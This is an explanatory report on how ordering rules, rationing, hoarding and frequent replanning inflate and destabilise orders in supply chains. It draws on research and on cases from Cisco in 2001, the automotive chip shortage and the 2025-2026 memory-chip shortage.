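Firms can build this trade-off into the ordering rule. With order smoothing, the program orders one week of expected demand plus only part of any further amount needed to reach the target. Suppose the target stays at 434, expected demand is 100, and customers buy 130. Under the ordinary rule, the program orders 130. If it adds only half of the 30 units beyond expected demand, it orders 115, and then 107 or 108 the following week if sales return to 100.

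As long as average demand is 100, this reduces the variance of the shop's orders to a third of the variance of demand and adds little to the shop's own costs, which rise from about 56 to 58 a week, with one more unit of safety stock. Correcting only a fifth of the gap reduces the variance to a ninth, but the shop then needs about 40 units of safety stock instead of 34, and its costs reach 67 a week.

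The drawback is larger when demand changes. The next table shows the results for the same permanent rise to 150 when smoothing is combined with the 5-week average. The safety stock stays at 34.

| Ordering rule | Order variance ÷ demand variance | Shop's weekly cost when demand is steady | Cost of the backlog after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-week average | 1.48 | 61 | 6,640 |
| 5-week average | 3.88 | 77 | 2,512 |
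| 5-week average, correcting half the gap | 1.63 | 74 | 3,390 |

In this example smoothing looks like a good compromise. Orders are nearly as steady as with the 20-week average, and the backlog costs about half as much. The backlog lasts nine weeks, compared with eight under the plain 5-week average, and costs about a third more. However, smoothing does not reduce the largest order after a permanent rise in demand. The shop still has to fill its pipeline for the higher demand and starts later, so its orders peak at 197 instead of 190.

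Smoothing looks much more costly in Arief's simulations. A rule that corrected 30% of the gap cut amplification in the semiconductor chain by 96%, from 427 to 16.3, but the first firm had a backlog almost all the time and its costs rose from 293 to 2,377. Much of this damage occurs because his rule applies the 30% to the entire gap, including the units that customers have just bought. In the running example, a shop using this rule would not order 100 units a week until it was 333 short of its target, and it would always have about 200 customers waiting. A rule that orders expected demand in full avoids this backlog.

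Arief also tried a different kind of smoothing, in which each order is a weighted average of past and current needs. Amplification fell to 258, and the last firm in the chain had a backlog less often than before. But the variance of its stock quadrupled and its costs more than doubled, from 1,743 to 4,028.

A planner who judged these rules only by how steady the orders were would therefore choose badly. In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Chen and Samroengraja reached a similar conclusion by modeling a factory with limited capacity that supplies several shops. A rule that gave the factory steadier orders did not necessarily lower the total cost of the chain.

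## Why does a shortage make planning systems order more than they need?

In the examples so far, every order arrived in full and on time. When a supplier runs late or short, its customers often order more than usual, even though their own customers want no more than before. The ordering formula itself produces some of this increase. Buyers also order more because they are competing for scarce goods, and they tend to hoard even when they have no one to compete with.

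### How a longer lead time raises the target

Suppose the shop in the running example still sells 100 units a week, but its supplier has fallen behind. The lead time used to be a steady 4 weeks, counted as before so that it equals the number of weeks the target covers. It now averages 8 weeks, with a standard deviation of 2. The usual formula for safety stock allows for both changes:

safety stock = z × √(L × σ² + d² × s²)

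Here z is 0.84, the number of standard deviations for a critical fractile of 0.8. L is the average lead time, σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand (20), d is average weekly demand (100), and s is the standard deviation of the lead time. The first term under the root is the ordinary variation in demand, which was already in the earlier formula. The second term accounts for late deliveries. If a delivery comes a week late, the shop has to meet another 100 units of demand, so a lead-time standard deviation of 2 weeks corresponds to a standard deviation of 200 units.

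| Supplier's lead time | Expected demand to cover | Safety stock | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 4 weeks | 400 | 34 | 434 |
| Steady 8 weeks | 800 | 48 | 848 |
| Average 8 weeks, standard deviation 2 | 800 | 175 | 975 |

The target has more than doubled although demand is the same. Most of the increase is the extra 400 units that must be on the way because goods take twice as long to arrive. The safety stock has grown fivefold, almost entirely because deliveries are unreliable. Even a perfect demand forecast would reduce it only from 175 to 168.

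When the program receives the new lead time, it raises the target by 541 units and orders 641, more than six weeks of sales. If the lead time later returns to 4 weeks, the target drops back to 434. The shop then orders nothing for five weeks and 59 units in the sixth.

The target jumps only if a person or program updates the lead time. If the database still lists 4 weeks, the target stays at 434. If a program updates the lead time automatically, a few late deliveries can have a large effect, because a shop usually has little other data on late deliveries from which to estimate the lead time's standard deviation. Estimating it at 3 weeks instead of 2 would raise the safety stock from 175 to 257.

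The formula is correct if the lead time doesn't depend on the shop's own orders. That assumption often fails during a shortage, when the supplier is late because it has more orders than it can fill. The shop's model of supply is then wrong, even if its objective is right.

### The rationing game

Even a buyer who expects deliveries on time may order too much if the supplier shares out scarce stock in proportion to orders. Suppose two buyers need 100 units each and the supplier has 150. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 and the other still orders 100, the first gets the 100 it needs and the other gets 50.

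The second buyer can do the same, but it now needs to order 400 to get its 100 units. The first must then order 800.

| First buyer orders | Second buyer orders | First buyer gets | Second buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 400 | 50 | 100 |
| 800 | 400 | 100 | 50 |

This is called the rationing game. In the example, each buyer's best order is twice the other's, so the orders never settle. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that proportional sharing may have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of orders where no buyer could do better by changing only its own order. In that case, a buyer can justify ordering any amount above its real need.

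In practice, buyers hold back because they might get everything they ordered. If the supplier suddenly had 1,200 units, it could fill both of the last orders in the table, and the first buyer would be left with 700 units it didn't need. A buyer who can cancel for free doesn't face this risk, so its excess order is a phantom order, which looks like demand to the supplier but is likely to vanish once supply recovers.

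Planning software can escalate orders in the same way without any strategic reasoning. Suppose unfilled orders lapse, and both buyers use a program that corrects for short deliveries by dividing the need by the share of the last order that arrived. After receiving 75 of 100 units, each program orders 133. Each buyer still gets 75, which is now only 56% of its order, so each program orders 178 next time. Orders grow by a third every round, but deliveries stay at 75 units per buyer.

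Each program orders too much because its objective counts only its own shortage and leaves out the units it takes from the other. A better demand forecast would not help, because both programs already have the correct figure for their demand, 100 units.

### Can a different sharing rule keep orders honest?

The supplier could remove the reason to exaggerate by using uniform allocation, which entitles every buyer to an equal amount and gives whatever one buyer doesn't want to the others. In the example, each buyer gets 75 units, and a buyer gains nothing by ordering 200. Lariviere and Cachon show that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every buyer orders the amount it wants.

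However, even when shops order honestly, the goods may not go where they are most useful. Suppose a large shop needs 200 units, a small one needs 50, and the supplier has 150. Under uniform allocation, the small shop gets all 50 units it needs and the large one gets 100, half of what it needs. This may be wasteful if the large shop loses more profit on each missing unit. But if the supplier gave more to shops that said they needed more, every shop would again have a reason to overstate its needs.

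In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere (1999) prove a general result about this conflict. In their model, one supplier with limited capacity serves several retailers. Each retailer knows its own best stock level but not the others'. Many rules for dividing the capacity lead retailers to order more than they need. Some rules lead them to order only what they need, but none of these maximises the retailers' total profit.

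An allocation rule that encourages retailers to inflate their orders may lead the supplier to build more capacity than it would if orders were honest. Switching to a rule that encourages honest orders can therefore lower profits for the supplier, the whole chain and even the retailers. So inflated orders are not always harmful overall, but they make it hard to tell how much capacity is needed. Cachon and Lariviere add that the supplier's capacity will still look much too small compared with the orders it receives.

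A supplier can also ignore current orders and allocate stock according to past sales. Cachon and Lariviere analyse this method, called turn-and-earn, in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*. It is common in the car industry. A dealer can no longer get more cars by inflating an order, but it can increase its future share by selling more now. It therefore has a reason to push sales in a quiet month to secure cars for a busy one.

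### Hoarding without rivals

Buyers can inflate their orders even when they don't compete for supply. Sterman and Dogan (2015) tested this in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* using the Beer Game. They built on an experiment by Croson and colleagues in which demand was constant and known, at four cases a week. Each supplier had only one customer and the factory had no capacity limit, so anything a player ordered would eventually arrive. Even so, 22% of the players at some point ordered more than 100 cases in a week, over 25 times the known demand.

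*When Less Leads to More*, an earlier analysis by Dogan and Sterman, examined a game with constant demand. Only nine of the 240 players made the obvious choice of ordering four cases every week, and the largest order was for 40,000. Distrust of teammates could justify ordering a few extra cases, but not 100, let alone 40,000.

Sterman's *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* describes how the large orders develop. A few players order slightly more than they need, and their suppliers run out. Players who receive only some of what they ordered then ask for more, both to catch up and to build a reserve because they no longer trust their suppliers. This makes the shortage worse and seems to confirm that the supplier is unreliable. When the factory finally delivers, everyone has too much and orders collapse.

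Dogan and Sterman tested whether players' orders followed this pattern. Their standard ordering rule assumes that a player wants a fixed number of cases on order. The alternative lets that number rise when deliveries slow down, so that a player who expects to wait twice as long wants twice as many cases on order. The alternative fitted no better for most players. The main problem was again that players overlooked goods already on order, with the median player taking account of only 16% of them.

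The alternative did much better for 11 retailers, wholesalers and distributors whose orders the standard rule explained poorly. On average, it explained 56% of the variation in their orders, compared with 24% for the standard rule. This is strong evidence of phantom ordering by some players, but the sample is small, and the researchers selected it because the standard rule had failed. In the 2015 paper, the behaviour also appeared mainly among the players who placed the largest orders. Sterman and Dogan speculate that stress triggers an old instinct to hoard.

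Software lacks this instinct, but it can easily contain the same calculation. Dogan and Sterman estimate the expected wait by dividing the goods on order by the goods received each week. A shop with 400 units on order and deliveries of 100 a week would get 4 weeks. If the supplier cuts deliveries to 50, the estimate becomes 8 weeks, and a shop that sells 100 a week will want 800 units on order. Once it has ordered them, the estimate becomes 16 weeks, because deliveries are still 50. The program counts every unit on order correctly but keeps raising its orders, because its formula doesn't distinguish a wait lengthened by its own orders from one lengthened by the supplier.

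### Runs on a supermarket warehouse

According to Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, earlier accounts, including those about Cisco, relied on managers' impressions, and no previous study had shown with data that buyers inflate their orders to game a supplier's rationing. They looked for this behaviour at the sixth-largest supermarket chain in China, where a single distribution centre in Shanghai supplied 73 large stores. Their data cover 3,251 store-product combinations, with products such as detergent, drinks and toilet paper, over 1,370 days from 2011 to 2014.

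Each morning the company's software recommended an order for every product. It used ten inputs, including average sales over the past 35 days, the season and the ideal safety stock, but not the amount left in the warehouse. A few hours later, staff in each store opened a spreadsheet that showed the recommendations next to the warehouse's stock. They changed about 10% of the orders.

The warehouse filled 95% of orders for a product when its stock was above the lowest tenth of its usual range, but only 36% when stock was in that lowest tenth. Staff could see a shortage coming because stock fell at a steady pace. On a typical day, a store had a 9.6% chance of ordering a given product. When warehouse stock was in its lowest tenth, the chance rose by about a third, to 12.8%. Of the 61 stores with enough data, 60 showed this pattern, and it was strongest for the products that the warehouse rationed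 most.

A surge in sales could produce the same pattern by both emptying the warehouse and prompting more orders. Bray and colleagues therefore controlled for past and future sales, prices and the store's own stock in various combinations, and the effect remained in all 16 versions of the analysis. Since the software's inputs did not include warehouse stock, the extra orders most likely came from the staff. Managers at two stores confirmed that their staff watched the warehouse and ordered early when it ran low. They thought it would be negligent not to.

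The warehouse filled orders in the sequence they arrived, almost always completely or not at all. A store therefore gained by ordering before the others and, unlike in the rationing game described earlier, gained nothing by exaggerating its order. Bray and colleagues compare this to a bank run, in which depositors withdraw money they really want because they fear it will soon be gone. A sharing rule that stops stores from exaggerating their orders doesn't prevent such a run.

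To estimate the damage, they modeled how the stores ordered and simulated what would have happened if staff could not see the warehouse's stock. The inventory runs raised the bullwhip effect, measured by comparing standard deviations, by between 6% and 19%. The increase was smallest for shipments to individual stores. It was largest for all the stores' combined orders of a product, because the stores reacted to the same low stock at the same time. Measured by variance, as in the earlier examples, the increase is roughly 13% to 43%.

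Most of the bullwhip effect in this chain came from ordering in batches, and only about a tenth came from the runs. Bray and colleagues consider that tenth more interesting because the company could remove it by hiding the warehouse's stock from the stores. Nobody has tried this in the stores, so the benefit is a prediction of their model.

The usual advice to share data is about showing a shop's sales to its suppliers, so the proposal does not conflict with it. A shop that sees its supplier's stock learns when to order before the stock runs out, so adding warehouse stock to the software's inputs might make matters worse. A program that minimises one store's costs could order early for the same reason the staff did, and it could check every product every day, whereas the staff adjusted one order in ten.

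### Hoarding in Kornai's shortage economy

Hoarding occurred on a much larger scale in the socialist economies of Eastern Europe. In *Resource Constrained versus Demand Constrained Systems*, Kornai (1979) distinguishes economies where demand limits production from those where supply bottlenecks limit it, and places the classical socialist economy in the second group. The state covered firms' losses almost automatically, which he calls a soft budget constraint, so money did little to limit what firms tried to buy. As Apricitas' *Capitalism and the Surplus Economy* summarises the argument, managers hoarded materials and workers, and shortages became permanent.

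As in the software case, each firm protects its own plan and makes supplies scarcer for everyone else. With a soft budget, someone else pays for surplus stock, so the buyer's own holding cost is close to zero. In the ordering formula, the critical fractile then approaches 1 and the target has no upper limit. In the example with unreliable deliveries, cutting the holding cost from 1 to 0.01 would raise the target from 975 to about 1,380.

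A firm that pays for its own stock has a reason to stop at 975. It also reduces its target when deliveries improve, so its hoarding tends to end in a surplus and a drop in orders. Kornai, by contrast, was explaining shortages that lasted as long as the state kept covering losses. His theory is about incentives across whole economies and is not direct evidence about planning software.

Parts of a private company can still have something like a soft budget. The supermarket staff in Shanghai earned bonuses based on sales, profits and how rarely they ran out of stock, but not separately on how much they held. A planning program set to meet a service level, without a cost for the stock this requires, has a similar bias toward ordering too much, as does a buyer who can cancel orders for free.

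### When a larger stock is right for one buyer and wrong for all

A shop should still respond to a shortage. If the lead time really averages 8 weeks with a standard deviation of 2, keeping the target at 434 would cost the shop about 1,480 a week, mostly because customers would be waiting for orders. Raising the target to 975 would cut that to about 290. A manager who blocked the increase as "over-ordering" would make the shop far worse off.

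These extra orders cause trouble when many shops place them at once. Suppose ten such shops share a supplier that is already working at its full capacity of 1,100 units a week. If one shop orders an extra 541 units, it takes up about half a week of the supplier's capacity, and the others hardly notice. If all ten do so, the extra 5,410 units take up nearly five weeks, and the lead time rises from 8 weeks to about 13. If the programs then use the longer lead time in their formulas, each target rises by another 500 units or so.

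In an online appendix, Bray and colleagues prove that joining a run on the warehouse can be the best choice for each store even though the run raises every store's costs. In their model, a product will go out of fashion at an unknown time, and the warehouse receives no more of it. Suppose 100 stores each expect to sell four more units, an unsold unit costs a store 1, and a missed sale costs it 4. While the warehouse has plenty of stock, each store keeps one unit. As soon as the warehouse is down to 600 units, every store takes six more, which empties the warehouse.

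With these numbers, their formulas give each store an expected cost of about 7.2 after the run, compared with about 3.7 if all the stores had kept only one unit while the warehouse still had stock. But a store that held back while the others ran would have an expected cost of about 12.8. No store can lower its cost by holding back alone, so improving each store's ordering program separately will not stop the run.

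Part of the loss comes from moving stock out of a shared warehouse, where it could go to whichever shop needed it. In the running example with steady deliveries, ten shops hold about 340 units of safety stock between them. If their demand is independent and a shared warehouse could supply them immediately, about 106 units held there would give the same protection, because high sales in one shop often coincide with low sales in another.

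Sharing stock helps much less when late deliveries are the main risk, since a late delivery affects all the shops at once. With the unreliable supplier, ten separate safety stocks total about 1,750 units, and a shared one would still need about 1,690. The shops do need large reserves here, whether or not they share them.

The timing of those reserves matters as much as their size. Ten shops that each add 541 units during a shortage compete for goods the supplier can't make quickly enough. In normal times the supplier can make 100 extra units a week, so it could produce the additional stock in about a year without delaying regular orders. A program that raises its target only after deliveries have slowed starts building its reserve when the supplier has no spare capacity.

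## How have inflated orders played out in real shortages?

When a shortage ends, customers cancel the orders they no longer need, and the supplier may be left with the parts it bought to fill them. This happened in spring 2001 to Cisco, the American company that sold about 80% of all internet routers. It wrote off $2.25 billion in surplus parts and purchase commitments, about a tenth of its sales for the year.

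### Cisco, 2000–2001

Cisco outsourced much of its manufacturing and reserved parts well in advance. According to its 2001 annual report, Cisco based these purchases on demand forecasts and built up extra stock of some parts with long lead times because of earlier shortages. According to a teaching case by ICMR, an Indian publisher of business case studies, the forecasts came from the sales force, whose figures included customers' duplicate orders.

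Long waits gave Cisco's customers good reason to place duplicate orders. Memory and optical components ran short early in 2000, and by October Cisco had a $3.8 billion order backlog, according to strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell*. That was more than half a quarter's sales. eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001) reports that Cisco was telling customers to expect a 26-week wait. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001), Ian Bell, a former Cisco manager, said some customers were "double- and triple-ordering" to get products on time. Bell left Cisco in 1999, so he did not see the peak of the boom from inside.

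In November 2000, Cisco's managers forecast growth of 50–60%, and they stood by that forecast in December (Nerney, 2001, *Investors Must Believe Their Own Eyes*). That same month, large customers such as Sprint and WorldCom cut their spending. According to Dataquest's *Cisco's Comeback*, chief executive John Chambers kept projecting 50% growth until 6 February and then lowered the figure only to 30%. Meanwhile, Cisco's stock of raw parts grew by more than 300% between the third and fourth quarters of 2000.

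Quarterly sales then fell from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, and Cisco (2002) reports a net loss of $2.7 billion for the quarter of the write-off. Cisco used or sold very little of the surplus. By the end of July 2001, it had scrapped $105 million of it, sold $89 million and used $49 million. It had also settled some purchase commitments for less than it had expected, which was the main reason it could reverse $187 million of the charge.

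Cisco blamed a sudden fall in demand. In the company's April announcement (Cisco, 2001), its finance chief said that demand had exceeded expectations for most of 2000 and that Cisco had kept adding stock to keep up. Neither this announcement nor the annual report's explanation of the charge mentions duplicate orders.

Cisco's account has some support, because Nortel, Lucent and Corning also announced huge write-downs in the first half of 2001, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. But this doesn't rule out duplicate orders. ICMR describes customers ordering similar equipment from Cisco and its competitors and planning to buy from whoever delivered first, which would have inflated several manufacturers' order figures at once. Cisco never published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the $2.25 billion came from duplicate orders and how much from the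 collapse of its customers.

Software played a smaller part than Cisco's reputation might suggest. Chambers had assured investors that the company's systems could forecast demand with near-scientific precision, and Cisco tried to balance its books every night. But the systems could only count orders quickly, and duplicate orders made those counts wrong. Salespeople supplied the projections, and executives kept to the growth forecast and chose to stockpile. Chambers later told analysts, "We never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude."

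### Why a supplier can't read demand from its order book

Armony and Plambeck (2005), in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, modeled how duplicate orders distort the figures of a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. A customer whose distributor is out of stock may try the other one, and if both are out, may order from both. When one order arrives, the customer cancels the other. Some customers lose patience and cancel everything.

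If the manufacturer doesn't know about the duplicates, it counts each one as a new customer:

estimated demand = true demand × (1 + α × P)

Here α is the share of customers willing to order twice, and P is the share of time when both distributors are out of stock. If half of customers would order twice and both distributors are out 60% of the time, the manufacturer overestimates demand by 30%.

The error can be much larger in a severe shortage. Suppose 200 customers arrive each week, the factory makes only 180 units, and both distributors are always out of stock. About 1,000 customers are waiting, and 2% of them give up each week. Half of all customers order from both distributors. The distributors serve those customers first, to avoid losing the sale to each other, so few duplicate orders are open at any moment.

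| Each week | What customers do | What the manufacturer records |
|---|---|---|
| New demand | 200 | 300 |
| Cancellations | 20 | 120 |
| Cancellations as a share of waiting orders | 2% | 12% |

The manufacturer overestimates both demand and customers' impatience, because 100 of the 120 cancellations come from people who have just received the product. If it expanded the factory to make 300 units a week, the shortage would end and customers would stop placing duplicate orders. Orders would then fall back to 200 a week, leaving a third of the factory idle.

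Armony and Plambeck also show that the overestimate of demand shrinks as capacity grows, so it is largest during a severe shortage, when a manufacturer is most likely to be deciding whether to expand.

Duplicate orders can lead a manufacturer to build too little capacity as well as too much. A customer who orders from two distributors takes whichever unit arrives first, so either distributor's stock can meet that customer's demand. When capacity is scarce, adding capacity can therefore prevent more lost sales than the manufacturer calculates, and if capacity is also expensive, the manufacturer may build too little. But in numerical experiments where the manufacturer repeatedly updated its estimates and adjusted its capacity, it ended up with too much.

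In the model, a manufacturer that can see the final customers' names can correct for duplicates by pairing orders that the same customer placed at about the same time and counting each pair once. In the example, removing 100 duplicates from 300 orders gives the correct demand of 200. This method fails if the second order went to a competing manufacturer, as ICMR says it often did in Cisco's case.

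Armony and Plambeck conclude that estimation errors, not just the downturn, caused Cisco's write-off. In MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*, Plambeck said that Cisco had failed to account for duplicate orders in its backlog and so expected high demand to continue. The model shows convincingly how this could happen, but it doesn't measure how much of Cisco's loss resulted from this error. The result on excess capacity also assumes stable demand, and demand for Cisco's products was far from stable in early 2001.

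### Car makers and chips, 2020–2023

Car makers first made the opposite mistake and ordered too few parts. When the pandemic closed their factories in spring 2020, they expected a long slump and cut their production plans. Most aimed to hold very little stock, so the lower plans soon reduced their orders for parts. MRP software passes such a cut on to every part almost automatically, but managers had chosen to build fewer cars.

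The software could not account for the chipmakers selling the freed capacity to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles, whose sales were rising. When car sales recovered later in 2020, the car makers were behind these other customers in the queue. A chip takes months to make, and a car maker has to test a different chip before using it as a replacement. MRP treats the lead time as fixed, but in this case it depended on whether the customer had kept its orders.

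The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce the industry's output by 7.7 million vehicles and its revenue by $210 billion that year. The cancelled orders explain only part of this loss. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip factory also stopped chip production in early 2021, and outbreaks of COVID-19 closed plants in Malaysia.

Buyers then began to order more than they used. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told Time magazine in 2021 that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, and concluded that someone in the supply chain was accumulating them. Liu had an interest in saying this because car makers were blaming TSMC for the shortage. Still, comparing chips delivered with chips used is a better test of hoarding than counting orders. The surplus became visible in chips for phones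 and computers in 2022, and in many chips for cars and industrial machines from late 2023, when customers cut their orders to use up their stock.

Toyota had prepared for a shortage. After the March 2011 earthquake disrupted its suppliers, including a major chip factory, it required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on the lead time. In February 2021, while other car makers were cutting production, Toyota said it had up to four months' supply. It kept most of its factories running through the spring and early summer.

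Toyota's chip buffer ran out in late summer 2021. In August, the company announced that it would make about 360,000 fewer vehicles in September than planned, a cut of 40%. COVID-19 outbreaks at parts suppliers in Southeast Asia also contributed to the cut. A four-month stock lasts only eight months if deliveries fall by half, and the chip shortage continued well into 2022.

Even so, the policy gave Toyota several months of production that its competitors lost. The suppliers had built up the stock in ordinary years, so building it did not add to the shortage. A cost-minimising program using data only from the quiet years before 2020 would probably have recommended a smaller stock. Toyota's managers chose a larger one because they remembered 2011.

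### Memory chips, 2025–2026

The current shortage is of memory chips, especially DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and servers. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. As of November 2026, the shortage shows no clear sign of ending. *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (Hindustan Times) predicts that it will last at least until new factories open in 2028, and SK Hynix, one of the three largest manufacturers, expects it to last until 2030.

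Much of the demand is real. Data centres for artificial intelligence use huge amounts of memory, and the three big manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have shifted production toward the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM, so phones and laptops would be short of memory even if no one were hoarding.

Some buyers are also stocking up. In late 2025, Maruccia cited an industry report that the computer makers Asus and MSI were "aggressively" stockpiling (*System builders are panic-buying memory, and it could spark a chip shortage*). Apacer, a Taiwanese maker of flash drives, has taken out loans to buy chips whenever they become available. An unnamed server-industry executive said that some firms order more than they need, according to La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia.

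Many of the most dramatic stories show scarcity rather than hoarding. Purism, a small American computer maker, searches eBay daily and buys chips in lots as small as five, but it needs them for customers who are already waiting. Other firms contact hundreds of independent brokers for the same parts. If the brokers pass these enquiries on, one buyer can look like many, even if it intends to buy only once.

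Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the demand is precautionary. Calculating it would require comparing the chips customers received with the chips they installed, and customers keep both figures private. Precautionary demand from data centres is also hard to separate from expected use. La Opinión mentions preliminary agreements for Samsung and SK Hynix to supply OpenAI with volumes that grow until 2029. Whether OpenAI will need all that memory depends on how many data centres it builds, so the agreements both meet expected use and insure against a shortage.

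Published statements don't settle the matter, because most come from companies with something to gain. Gerry Chen, the chief executive of Team Group, which makes memory products, warned in November that soon "even money can't buy goods". Such a warning gives customers a reason to buy early, and his company's quarterly revenue had just reached a record of about $312 million. Buyers who want a larger share also benefit from describing their need as urgent. Reports conflict even on basic facts. Hindustan Times reports that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM through 2029, whereas Herbst reports long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

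Some evidence suggests that final demand is weaker than orders. *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* (Han, 2026) reported in July that lead times were lengthening although demand for finished products was uneven. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% this year. But high memory prices are reducing phone sales, so a fall in shipments doesn't prove that manufacturers had ordered too much. *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (Pritchard, 2026) reported at the end of November that the research firm TrendForce saw a slowdown in DRAM buying. This could mean that buyers have enough stock or can no longer afford the prices.

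So far, buyers have borne most of the cost. One developer of driver-assistance systems paid up to 40 times its budgeted price for a component. Any glut would come later. Herbst cites Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who points out that memory booms have always ended once new factories started producing. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity.

Reports of this shortage describe people making the decisions, with procurement teams working from spreadsheets in "war rooms", calling brokers and flying to South Korea to meet suppliers. Planning programs probably increase orders when someone enters a longer lead time, for the reasons in the previous section, but no published evidence shows by how much.

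### What suppliers do about it

According to La Opinión, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix have started asking customers who the final user is and how much it will take, to try to judge whether the demand is real. TSMC also checked demand in 2021, when Liu had his staff compare several sources of data to find out which customers truly needed chips. Such checks can expose a broker who is hoarding chips for resale. They work less well on a buyer with a real project of uncertain size, because it can honestly name a user for every chip and still end up needing only half of them.

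**Contracts that customers cannot cancel** make inflated orders costly. An analyst at Citi told Hindustan Times that memory suppliers now want binding contracts of up to five years, with customers prepaying 25–30% of the cost. The critical fractile gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a device maker loses $100 in profit for every $48 chip it lacks. If it can cancel for free, surplus orders cost it nothing, so it has no reason to limit them. If it forfeits a 30% prepayment, each surplus chip costs $14.40, and it should order enough to meet its needs with a probability of 87%. If it must pay in full for chips it can't resell, that probability falls to 68%. So even under a strict contract, a buyer that loses this much from shortages should order more than it expects to use.

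These contracts also do not remove the surplus. In 2021 the American chipmaker Microchip offered priority to customers who placed a year of orders they could not cancel. Many customers built up stock and later bought much less. Microchip ended the programme in 2024, and its sales fell by about 42% in the year to March 2025. The contracts protected its income for a while, but the orders still exceeded what its customers would use. Cisco was the buyer in such commitments in 2001, and it had to pay suppliers to be released from them.

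A contract does not guarantee delivery either. Chen says Team Group cannot get enough volume under its contracts and has to buy the rest at prices 30–50% higher. Suppliers pulled out of agreements with Framework, an American computer maker, after its customers had already ordered. Buyers who expect such shortfalls have another reason to order from more than one supplier. Smaller firms often cannot afford long contracts.

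**Allocation by past sales** removes the benefit of inflating a current order, but it favours customers who bought more in the past. If chipmakers had allocated their 2021 capacity by 2020 sales, car makers would have received little because they had bought little. New customers have no past sales to count. A similar problem has already arisen in the memory shortage. Wang (2026) reports in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* that a Japanese distributor has stopped accepting new customers because it cannot fully supply its existing ones.

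Shared sales data lets a supplier compare orders with what final customers buy. In Cisco's case, this might have shown that much of the backlog had no separate customer behind it. But in a shortage, sales understate demand because supply limits them. A phone maker that sold 50,000 phones because it could get only 50,000 memory chips may have had customers for 80,000. If it orders 100,000 chips next time, the supplier can see that the order is twice the sales, but not that 80,000 would have been enough.

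## Does replanning more often solve the problem in factories?

Many of the plans described so far went wrong because they used outdated information. One remedy is to replan as soon as the data change, and factories commonly do this with rolling-horizon planning. The program schedules many weeks ahead, the factory carries out the first week, and the program then recalculates the whole schedule with the latest orders and stock counts. The plan for a later week may change several times before that week arrives, which can disrupt work that suppliers and workshops have already started in preparation.

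Customers increasingly send manufacturers updated forecasts. *How Periodic Forecast Updates Influence MRP Planning Parameters* simulates a factory that uses material requirements planning (MRP) to replan, and finds that these updates disturb the factory's production orders.

### How one cancelled bicycle creates a shortage of tubes

Suppose a factory assembles 100 bicycles a week and has 299 frames in stock. It welds frames in batches that take two weeks, and each batch must cover four weeks of assembly. Every frame needs a set of tubes. The factory has 320 sets and buys more in lots of 400 that arrive four weeks after it orders them.

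The factory needs 100 frames in week 3 but has only 99 left. MRP therefore plans a batch of 301 frames for the start of that week, so welding has to begin in week 1. The factory has enough tubes for this batch. It also orders 400 sets in week 1 for the next batch, and they will arrive in week 5, just in time.

Then a customer cancels one bicycle due in week 3. The 299 frames now last until the end of that week, so the batch moves to week 4 and has to cover weeks 4 to 7.

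| | Original schedule | One bicycle fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Welding starts | Week 1 | Week 2 |
| Frames in the batch | 301 | 400 |
| Tube sets in stock | 320 | 320 |
| Tube sets missing | 0 | 80 |
| Latest date to order tubes | Now | Three weeks ago |

Demand has fallen by one bicycle, and the program now reports an overdue order for tubes, even though the factory can still meet demand. It could weld 320 frames in week 2, which would last into week 7, and weld the other 80 in week 5, when tubes ordered now would arrive. The shortage exists only because the batch rule requires each batch to cover four full weeks of demand. A planner who looked closely would notice this, but one who handles thousands of parts might pay for express delivery.

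If the customer reinstates the order for the bicycle a week later, the need for that one frame means the batch should have started in week 1 and is already late.

Practitioners call this instability nervousness, a term that Bregni, D'Avino and Schiraldi trace to Daniel Steele in 1975. *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System* (Greenwood, 2001) compares schedules for purchased parts at Hamilton Sundstrand, an aerospace manufacturer, and identifies batch rules as a possible reason why changes grow as they pass down to the parts. *Revisiting rescheduling* (Li and Disney, 2016) defines nervousness in terms of the forecasts of future orders that a firm gives its suppliers, so a supplier can suffer from it even when the final orders are fairly steady.

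### Plans that change when demand doesn't

Rolling-horizon planning can cause nervousness even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose a workshop needs 100 units every week. Each production run costs 250 to set up, storing a unit for a week costs 1, and the program plans four weeks ahead.

In week 1, the cheapest plan is to make 200 units in week 1 and 200 in week 3, for a total cost of 700. A week later, the workshop still has the 100 units it needs for week 2, and the plan extends to week 5. One batch of 300 for weeks 3 to 5 costs 550, which is 50 less than two smaller batches, so the program raises the order for week 3 from 200 to 300. In week 3, the plan extends to week 6, two batches of 200 are cheapest again, and the order drops back to 200. A supplier that had prepared parts for 300 units has parts for 100 left over.

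The objective causes the switch to batches of 300, because each calculation ignores all costs after the last week of the plan. Over a long period, batches of 200 cost 175 a week and batches of 300 cost about 183, so the switch was never worthwhile.

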